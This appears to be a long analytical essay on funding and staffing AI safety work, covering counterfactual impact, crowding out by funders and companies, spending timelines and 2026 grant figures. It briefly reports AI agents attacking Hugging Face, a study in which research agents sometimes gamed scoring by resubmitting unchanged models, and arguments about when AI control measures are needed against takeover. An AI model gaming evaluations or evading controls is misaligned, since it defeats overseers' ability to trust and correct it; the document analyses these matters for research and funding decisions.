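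The career estimate in the previous section assumed that, without the student, nobody would have done 30 per cent of the student's work. That figure would be about right if the next candidate were 70 per cent as good as the student and certain to get the job. It would be much too low for a post that the employer can't otherwise fill, and too high for one with several equally good applicants.

Sempere considers seven equally good applicants, all with nothing else to do, for a post worth 100 units. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero. The Shapley values are 87.5 units for the organisation and 1.8 for each applicant. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the values for six applicants.) With only one applicant, the applicant and the organisation get 50 each. So when there are many applicants, most of the credit goes to whoever created the post. People who can set up good organisations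 might add more that way than by competing for jobs at existing ones.

It can be hard to tell from outside how crowded a field is. A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal complained that effective altruism organisations say they desperately need people but reject thousands of very smart applicants. Muehlhauser answered that he has hired several generalists early in their careers, but can take only so many before he needs more experienced managers. Another reader pointed out that the people he named had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. An employer can have far too many applicants but far too few it wants to hire. Someone just below its standard adds nothing by applying, while someone above it may be nearly irreplaceable. Because applicants can't easily tell which they are, applying is often worth the time.

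If ten people are each about to release a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, each is replaceable and can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without her. Sempere's calculation assigns a tenth of the harm to each. An individual may still be right that her release makes no difference to the harm, but not if her refusal makes it easier for the others to refuse.

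### When other funders step back

Donors replace each other too. Suppose you give $1 to a project, and other funders respond by withdrawing c dollars and spending them on something w times as good as the project. Your dollar then does as much good as

1 − c + cw

dollars would do if nobody responded. A negative c means that your gift attracts money from others. Sempere gives several cases involving bed nets, which fit this formula:

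| How another funder responds to your $1 million | c | w | Your impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws $500,000 and has no other use for it | 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Withdraws $500,000 and spends it on something half as good | 0.5 | 0.5 | $750,000 |
| Adds $400,000 that it would have spent on something half as good | −0.4 | 0.5 | $1.2 million |

Crowding out loses no value if the others have an equally good use for their money (w = 1). A small donor's estimate of how much good her gift to AI safety does therefore depends heavily on her opinion of the large funders. Suppose Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project in full, and she pays instead. If she thinks its next grant is 80 per cent as good as that project, her dollar is worth 80 cents even though c is 1. If Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to make another grant this year, the money stays unspent for now and w is probably lower.

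Organisations that want to depend less on one funder may value her money more than this suggests. A charity that gets half its income from small donors can survive a disagreement with its largest funder, and the formula leaves out this benefit.

Trying to avoid crowding out can also backfire. Two donors might each be willing to fund a $1 million project alone, but be tempted to wait in the hope that the other will pay. If each independently has a 70 per cent chance of paying, there is a 9 per cent chance that neither does and the project closes. They would do better to agree on a split, even one that seems unfair to one of them.

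### Companies that already pay for safety

AI companies also respond to what outsiders do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety research has moved from universities to the companies and well-funded non-profits. A September 2026 essay on online AI safety forums discussed what the companies' incentives imply for outsiders who add to this work.

Its author assumes that companies pay for safety because it improves their brand and protects them from lawsuits and regulation. A company will then spend on safety until another dollar would earn just as much if spent on making AI more capable. Suppose the next $1 million of safety work earns a company 200/S million dollars, where S is the total spent on such work in millions of dollars, and the next $1 million of capabilities work earns it $2 million. These returns are equal when S is 100, so the company wants $100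 million of safety work in total. If donors pay for $20 million of that work, the company will spend only $80 million, and the total stays the same. In the terms used above, c is 1. If the company uses the $20 million it saved to develop AI faster, w is negative and the donors have done slight harm.

On this model, someone who takes a job training a company's models not to do obviously harmful things also has close to zero impact, because commercial incentives would have led the company to do that work anyway.

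The author makes several exceptions:

- People who care about existential risk may do the work better than people who only want good scores on safety tests, and may keep a company from hiding problems instead of solving them.
- Some companies may spend more on existential safety than commercial incentives require.
- Some work reduces existential risk but has little commercial value, such as ambitious alignment research or methods for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty. Companies have no reason to cut their budgets when others do this.
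- A safety researcher can influence her colleagues, or give away much of her salary.

The author also thinks that ignoring this effect has not misled funders much so far, because companies had little commercial reason to do safety work that matters for existential risk. That changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies now have much stronger reasons to invest in safety, so outside work is more likely to replace theirs.

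This result depends heavily on outsiders doing the same work as the company. If only half of their $20 million has commercial value to the company, it cuts its own spending by $10 million and total spending rises by $10 million. Outside research can also make the company's own work more productive. Suppose outsiders develop a method that doubles what every safety dollar achieves. With the logarithmic benefits assumed here, the company still gains 200/S from its next million, so it keeps spending $100 million and gets twice as much safety. If its benefits levelled off faster, it would cut its budget and lose part of that improvement.

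Companies also underinvest in some research because competitors can copy the results. A general method may be worth a great deal to the industry but little to the company that pays for it. If no company would have developed the method, outsiders who work on it don't displace any company's spending. This applies more to theoretical work than to, for example, stopping one company's chatbot from insulting its users.

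A donor who accepts the model should therefore fund work that a company wouldn't soon pfor anyway. She could also try to make safety more profitable for companies, which would raise the total in the example. If a liability law doubled the company's benefit from safety to 400/S, the company would aim for a total of $200 million instead of $100 million.

### Work that prevents warnings

The same essay describes a slower response by governments and the public. Visible incidents make people more aware of a risk, which leads to more safety work and regulation. Incidents then become rarer, awareness fades and effort falls again. The essay compares this to a thermostat that keeps safety at whatever level looks adequate to people. That level may be far below what is needed if AI systems only appear to be safe.

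Suppose a project worth 10 units of safety prevents an incident that would have led companies and governments to add 6 units, so its net effect is 4 units. If the incident would instead have led to a treaty worth 50 units, the project does net harm. Work that neither prevents nor hides incidents avoids this problem. The author recommends political advocacy in particular, because a large incident is more likely to lead to good policy if someone has a plan ready and can explain to politicians what happened.

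The thermostat responds late and unevenly, and governments might do too little or too much after an incident. The author also limits the argument to an early period, when AI systems could not take over the world even if nobody tried to contain them. During that period, controls may suppress useful warnings. They become vital later, when AI systems could take over without controls but not with them. The author concludes that companies should perhaps not introduce control techniques yet, but is unsure how long introducing them would take.

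Nobody knows when the second period begins. Suppose that having controls in place during the second period is worth 20 times as much as the extra warnings they would suppress during the first. Companies should then introduce the controls as soon as the chance that the second period has begun exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the controls take a year to introduce, companies should start when there is a 5 per cent chance that the second period will have begun by the time the controls are ready.

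An incident that people fail to prevent may not help much either. The author points out that a small early incident can lead to safety work that prevents a larger, more persuasive one, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. COVID-19 was a far larger warning than any AI incident, yet the author thinks pandemic preparedness might be better today if well-funded organisations had campaigned for it beforehand. Warnings seem to be most useful when advocates are ready to use them, which makes the case for advocacy more convincing than the case against preventing incidents.

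If donors spend more on advocacy, technology companies will probably respond by spending more on lobbying. The author expects the companies to need much more money than the advocates to have the same influence, because people distrust the companies and the truth is on the advocates' side. Opponents of regulation would presumably also say the truth is on their side. Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect the companies to need more, since a company with a large lobbying budget gains less from each extra dollar than a small advocacy group does.

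### Safety work that brings deployment forward

Companies may also respond to safety work, without any bad intentions, by releasing systems they would otherwise have held back. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally kills someone is unprofitable, so its maker keeps it off the market until researchers have fixed the fault. A developer will usually accept more risk than would be best for humanity, because most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people. If research brings the risk just below the level she accepts, she may release a system that the world would be better off without.

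The argument is most worrying when some dangers are hard to see. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. One example is a model that helps people build biological weapons on request. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may allow deployment before they are solved. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative value, and that the most important task is to make illegible problems legible.

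Suppose leaders will deploy a system once the risk they can see falls to 5 per cent. This visible risk is now 8 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year. A hidden risk, now 12 per cent, falls by two points a year. For simplicity, we add the two to get the total risk. Extra work on the visible risk could bring it down to 5 per cent after one year instead of three.

| | Deployment | Visible risk then | Hidden risk then | Total |
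|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait, no extra work | after 3 years | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Leaders wait, extra work | after 1 year | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Leaders deploy after 1 year anyway, no extra work | after 1 year | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Leaders deploy after 1 year anyway, extra work | after 1 year | 5% | 10% | 15% |

If leaders would wait, the extra work raises the total risk by four points. If they would deploy after a year anyway, it lowers the risk by two points. In this example, the work is harmful on balance if the chance that they would wait is above one third.

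Several people who replied to Wei Dai doubt that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy even if someone showed their leaders a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. The essay and its first replies came well before the attack on Hugging Face, and companies now have stronger reasons to hold a system back. That makes this particular harm more likely, although it is good in most other ways.

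Wei Dai responded by restricting the claim to problems that are likely to delay deployment. This is a sensible correction, but researchers still have to work out which problems those are. It also means that a project's value can change. Once researchers have persuaded leaders that an illegible problem is serious, further work on solving it may start to bring deployment forward, and he suggests that they then consider moving to another problem.

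Other commenters questioned the reasoning itself. Legibility is a matter of degree, and working on a partly understood problem may be the best way to get others to understand it. One commenter distrusted any argument that we should avoid a straightforwardly good change because others will respond badly to it. Wei Dai also mentions alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that progress on obscure problems can depend on solving obvious ones first. For instance, people may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones.

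How much harm an early deployment does depends on how AI systems fail. If their failures get worse gradually, research that fixes the faults of current systems should also reduce the damage from later ones. If systems appear safe until they fail suddenly, fixing the early faults removes the losses that would have kept developers cautious. A researcher who can't tell which is true could follow a rule that one commenter attributes to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, which is to look for problems that AI companies are not working on today but will need to have solved by the time they deploy transformative AI. Such work displaces little of what companies already do, and it is unlikely to hasten a release while they don't see the problem as a reason to wait.

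## Spending and working now or later

In the models so far, a researcher-year has the same value whenever it happens, as long as it comes before the danger. In practice, its value can vary severalfold with the date. Training new researchers takes years to produce results, so it is best done early. Early research on the faults of one kind of AI system, however, may be wasted if developers have moved on to another kind by the time the danger arrives.

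### Why the date matters

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord says the main reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find out that another risk was more important, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have worked better.

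Ord also gives several reasons to start early. Changing a movement's direction helps more if it happens sooner, and people who learn skills early can use them for longer. Work that brings in more people or money can grow exponentially for a while, and he thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growing too fast is risky, though, because it can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Finally, some research has to happen in stages, each building on the last. Ord was least sure about this reason, since the business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

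Ord found it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These rough judgements relied on surveys in which AI experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building to specialist technical work. That shift should come sooner if AGI is closer than those experts estimated.

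Uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct research early, as Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out. If AI arrives soon, only people working today can make it safer, and there will have been less time for others to work on the problem. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work on the first, divided by its value on the second, is

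(p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (R_later ÷ R_soon)

where p is the probability of each scenario, n measures how well people can aim today's work at it, and R is the total that people will have spent on it by the time AI arrives. The median estimates of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but extra work on it still came out about three times as valuable.

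His second model assumes that work today attracts a proportional amount of work later. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, and the median estimate was that they had done three times as much for the later scenario. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

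Neither result is robust. Only five people estimated the ratio of total resources, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the first model favours early scenarios only if this ratio is above 3. Both models also assume that success is worth the same whenever AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* questions this, because the value of a future without an AI takeover may depend on when AI arrives.

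### Research and influence as stocks

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast a funder should spend. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Let M be her money, K the stock of research and I the stock of influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how AGI is developed, through personal connections or policy.

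If she spends x a year on research and y on influence, then with Cook's best guesses for the constants the stocks change each year by

- money: g × M − x − y
- research: x^0.3 − 0.03 × K
- influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here g is the growth rate of her money, which starts at 20 per cent and falls towards 8.5 per cent. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Returns diminish with the rate of spending, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's models they diminish with the total spent. A funder who spreads a sum evenly over two years therefore gets 1.62 times as much research as one who spends it all in one year, which is a strong reason not to leave all the spending until the end.

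Both stocks also lose value. Half of the research becomes obsolete in about 23 years, and half of the influence disappears in 2.8 years, for instance because the companies the funder can influence fall behind. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. The factor c is the influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02. But the term I^0.3 means that people who already have influence can get more cheaply.

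The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is:

P = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w is the importance of research, and ρ describes how well research and influence can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1, and when ρ is very negative the scarcer one limits preparedness. Cook chose 0.3. If AGI arrives when preparedness is P, the chance that it goes well follows an S-shaped curve,

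Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

where l sets how steep the curve is and P₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance. The funder then chooses x and y for every year to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × a(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where a(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The last factor is a discount of 2 per cent a year, mostly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

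### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer gave the funder $4 billion to start with and solved the equations numerically for three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, its chance of going well would have been 25 per cent in the easy case, 10 per cent in the medium case and 4 per cent in the hard case. The table shows roughly what share of her capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the relative improvement in U over spending a constant 4 per cent.

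| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5–6.5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 per cent a year. Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate in every row, most of all in the hard case. In that case, the funder starts on the flat part of the S-curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. If she expects to have decades, she can let her money grow until she can afford to reach the steep part, but eight years is too short for that.

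The amount of money matters for the same reason. With ten times as much, the funder should spend much faster, and with a tenth as much she should save. An extra $400 million raises U from 31.7 to 33.2 per cent, or by about 0.004 percentage points per $1 million. A higher discount rate also favours spending sooner, while slower growth in her capital favours spending later. The best spending rate rises if research gets cheaper as it accumulates, but also if it gets more expensive. The second result is harder to explain, and Cook and Corlouer left it for later work.

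The rates in the table depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. When he later drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he thought plausible, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These runs used few samples and, unlike the table, allowed for some last-minute spending once AGI was clearly close. An earlier toy model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also gave low rates. With a median timeline of ten years, the best plan was to spend 5 per cent a year for the first decade, and with a median of 100 years it was to spend nothing for the first 50. Shorter timelines call for faster spending in these models, but the best rates differ several-fold between them.

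Cook and Corlouer's second model shows how much depends on assumed growth. The funder in this model builds up capacity (people, skills and trust) and later uses it up in a burst of direct work. The burst peaks after the most likely date of AGI, because her capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this result was absurd enough to discredit the model. It is at least a good reason not to assume that a movement can keep growing by 20 to 40 per cent a year.

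### What has changed since 2022

The $4 billion came from an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion in total. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Excluding his money, the movement's funds had grown by about 6 per cent a year since 2015, far less than the 20 per cent Cook and Corlouer assumed. When they tested a growth rate of 5 per cent, the best spending rate fell but stayed above funders' actual rate at the time.

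Their timelines are out of date too. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. Cook soon listed shorter forecasts and lower funding among the updates he wanted to make, in a reply to comments. Those two updates would change the results in opposite directions. The column for a 2030 median is based on eight years of preparation, but anyone who still expects AGI in 2030 now has about four. The 3 per cent spending rate is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving has sped up its grants and funders expect large new donations from people who own shares in AI companies.

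A more basic assumption was that progress in AI does not affect safety research. Cook and Corlouer didn't expect this assumption to change their results much, but it is now probably the most doubtful part of the model, because AI systems have started to do some safety research.

### What automated researchers can do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to fix ten common faults in AI models, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents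 repeated this for up to 48 hours. A monitoring system rejected code that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data, and a separate evaluator disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved the scores for all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

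For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 per cent.

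An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The $960 leaves out the computing power for training and the work of the people who built the experiment and validated the benchmarks.

The comparison with humans gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers submitted one idea without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The unseen benchmark is better evidence that the methods work, but only for faults that people already know how to measure. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous faults may also appear only when an AI system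 works on its own for days, which would make each experiment far slower. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title describes the result more accurately.

### Leaving work to later AI systems

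A shortage of researchers has limited this kind of work until now. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents can soon test hundreds of training methods for the price of one day of a researcher's time, a person who spends this year testing them by hand is doing work that will soon cost very little.

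Some people draw the same conclusion about money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for giving most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a donor who takes this possibility seriously could expect her investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, and shouldn't treat the arrival of AGI as a hard deadline for spending.

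AI labour can make human labour less or more valuable, depending on whether the two do the same work. Suppose that before AGI arrives, people will have put 10,000 researcher-years into work that benchmarks can score, and agents will have added the equivalent of another 90,000. With logarithmic returns, one more human year of this work is worth a tenth of what it would have been without the agents. Now suppose people put 1,000 researcher-years into judging whether the results show that a system is safe, which agents can't do reliably. Another human year of judging is worth at least as much as it would have been without the agents, and probably more, because there are more results to judge.

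Such judgements may stay with humans for some time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what test results imply about how a system would behave in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before that happens.

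*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, because automated researchers could do a huge amount of work to improve methods for evaluating AI research. This seems right where people can independently check whether an evaluation method works. Otherwise, they need to develop such a check before they rely on automated researchers, so developing one is a good thing to work on now.

Other work needs lead time for more ordinary reasons. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that new staff need time to become useful and organisations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers or AI companies. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds that people should spend while humans still have some power, and that gifts today create more opportunities to give over the next one to five years. MacAskill himself says the best option will often be to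 spend now on whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. The two sides mostly disagree about how much of today's ordinary giving has that effect.

A donor can turn these considerations into a minimum rate of return. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* imagines valuing $1 for a favourite project today as much as $1.70 for a similar project in a year. If the later money could go to any project, $1.40 would be enough, because a better project might turn up. A donor with these preferences should wait only if their investments will return more than 40 per cent over the year. If that threshold stayed the same every year, a tenfold return over five years (58 per cent a year) would justify waiting, but a tenfold return over seven years (39 per cent a year) would not.

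### Choosing between 2026 and 2030

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on safety research in 2026 or invest it until 2030. She could buy four researcher-years of work in 2026. By 2030, investment returns and cheap AI labour would let her buy the equivalent of 20, which we assume would take effect at once. If AGI arrives before 2030, the field will have done 20,000 researcher-years of work by the time it arrives, and her money will have helped only if she spent it in 2026. If AGI arrives later, the field will have done 100,000 researcher-years, including AI labour.

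We also assume that the remaining risk is 10 per cent in both cases, that each doubling of effort removes a tenth of it, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The table shows how much her $1 million lowers the risk.

| Expected arrival of AGI | Chance that it arrives before 2030 | Effect of spending in 2026 | Effect of spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 74% | 2.4 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
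| 2031 | 55% | 1.9 in a million | 1.4 in a million |
| 2036 | 33% | 1.4 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| 2046 | 18% | 1.0 in a million | 2.5 in a million |

The earlier date is better if the chance of AGI before 2030 is above about 44 per cent, which corresponds to an expected arrival less than about seven years from now. If she expects AGI later than that, she should wait.

Even cheaper AI labour adds little to the case for waiting if everyone else buys it too. If her money bought the equivalent of 100 researcher-years in 2030 instead of 20, and nothing else changed, waiting would be better unless she expected AGI within 2.3 years. But if the field's total effort also grows fivefold, to 500,000 researcher-years, her 100 researcher-years lower the risk by no more than 20 would have in the smaller field. She should then spend now if she expects AGI within about six years.

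The expected date can mislead someone who is very uncertain. If the funder gives equal weight to the first and last rows of the table, spending now is slightly better because there is a 46 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2030, even though her average estimate of 11.5 years would suggest waiting. Many people are even more uncertain. According to *Monday AI Radar 18*, Ord's 80 per cent range for AI with transformative effects on the world now runs from 3 to 100 years. He favours a balanced portfolio across the field, though Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, reports that Ord sees special advantages in work aimed at short timelines because it is more concrete and more neglected.

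The funder could also pay for training in 2026. Suppose this achieves nothing if AGI arrives before 2030, but is worth 30 researcher-years if it arrives later, because the people she trains can direct and check AI labour. Whatever she believes about when AGI will arrive, training is then better than waiting, because both help only if it arrives later and training helps more. She should spend the money now, on research if she expects AGI within about five years and on training if she expects it later.

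## Money and people in AI safety in 2026

The choice between 2026 and 2030 depended partly on how much effort the whole field will have put in by then, for which we assumed a figure. The real figures are uncertain because the field is growing fast and people disagree about who belongs to it.

### How many people work on AI safety

A headcount from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other work, such as policy research and advocacy. Its author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022, so the total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years.

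The author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each work on safety. The list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others. An exponential curve fitted to staff numbers at the technical organisations gives growth of 21 per cent a year since 2010.

Some of the apparent growth since 2022 probably comes from a better search. Organisations founded by 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 non-technical staff on the new list. Unless they have nearly tripled that staff since then, the earlier figure of 100 was too low.

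The new list also has errors. It counts 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. He added that the list omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. But it also includes one organisation twice and counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a staff member thinks perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant. The researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

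The total also depends on which kinds of work we include:

| What we count | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Non-profits, universities and start-ups on the list | about 860 |
| Adding safety and governance teams at AI companies | about 970 |
| Adding the British, European and American government bodies | about 1,100 |
| Adding academic work that helps indirectly | about 1,600 to 2,000 |

The company figure is the most doubtful. The list includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, less than 4 per cent of the field. But one safety researcher wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Either the list misses most of Anthropic's safety staff, or the researcher was including people from the safety community who now work on other things.

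The academic figure is a guess. An older estimate put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at around 90,000. Most of them do nothing for safety, but those making models more robust or easier to inspect may help. If one in 20 does relevant work, and each contributes a fifth as much as a dedicated safety researcher, they add the equivalent of 900 people. A critic of that estimate guessed that the safety community itself does about 70 per cent of the valuable work, which would make the outside contribution equivalent to about 470 people.

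The choice of what to count therefore changes estimates of neglectedness by a factor of about two. That is small compared with the differences between causes, but as large as many differences between jobs.

### How much money donors give

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

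Much of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in later years, because many grants last for several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

Grant records and funders' announcements give a rough picture of the rest. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here because it includes other AI safety grants.

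| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | $20–30 million | $50–60 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

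Some money appears twice because funders also give through each other. Longview's 2026 figure is the amount it moved in the first half of the year, doubled.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an even weaker guide to AI safety spending. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and plans to give at least $1 billion this year, but Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists life sciences, jobs and community programmes among the recipients. Even its work on "A.I. resilience" includes protecting young users and preparing for natural pandemics. In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million. It has also pledged $25 billion, but without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Without the foundation, the 2026 total is about $1.5 billion, close to a separate estimate of $1.6 billion that uses a stricter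 definition of AI safety.

### What a sixfold rise implies

Between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose about sixfold. If the whole field's resources had risen as much and nothing else had changed, the marginal dollar would do a sixth as much good as in 2024 under logarithmic returns. With η = 0.375, the value Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's charities, it would do about half as much.

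But η applies to everyone's combined spending, which has probably grown less. The next table compares several measures. The second and fourth rows use invented round numbers because we don't know what companies and governments spend on relevant work, or how much donors had given in total by the end of 2024.

| Measure of resources | Growth | Marginal value, logarithmic | Marginal value, η = 0.375 |
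|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments, 2024 to 2026 | 6-fold | 17% | 51% |
| The same, plus a constant $1 billion a year from companies and governments | 1.7-fold | 58% | 82% |
| All philanthropic grants, 2025 to 2026 | 3.3-fold | 31% | 64% |
| All grants ever made, 2024 to 2026, if they came to $1 billion by the end of 2024 | 3.4-fold | 30% | 64% |

Cumulative grants are the better measure if researchers are using up the easier problems, and annual grants are better if money is arriving faster than the field can train people.

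The returns curve has also moved. If we take the sixfold rise at face value, a dollar in 2026 does as much good as a dollar did in 2024 only if other changes have made it six times as valuable under logarithmic returns, or twice as valuable with η = 0.375.

Greater urgency could provide part of this. Coefficient Giving says it is making grants faster partly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years. In the previous section's example, moving the expected arrival of AGI from 2046 to 2031 nearly doubled the effect of money spent in 2026.

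Researchers can also work on more problems now, though these may not be the ones that matter most. In July 2026 they could study a real attack by AI agents, which Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Bigger grants let them run experiments with more computing power. But the researcher who wrote about Anthropic's share of the talent also reported that the field's most ambitious technical programmes, including attempts to reverse-engineer how models work, had not yet produced major results.

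If urgency has doubled the value of a dollar since 2024 and new problems have then raised it by another 50%, a sixfold rise in resources leaves the marginal dollar worth half what it was in 2024 under logarithmic returns. With η = 0.375, it would be worth about 1.5 times what it was in 2024. So we can't tell from the growth in spending alone whether AI safety has become a worse place to give.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the money. Suppose the headcount keeps growing by 40 per cent a year, its average rate from 2022 to 2025, while philanthropic grants rise 3.3-fold from 2025 to 2026. In the earlier model, where effective resources are the square root of money times workers, an extra dollar in 2026 is worth 31 per cent of what it was in 2025, while an extra worker is worth 71 per cent.

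### Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders own about 10 per cent of it, which The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values at roughly $150 billion. The founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, a commitment that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts at $112 billion.

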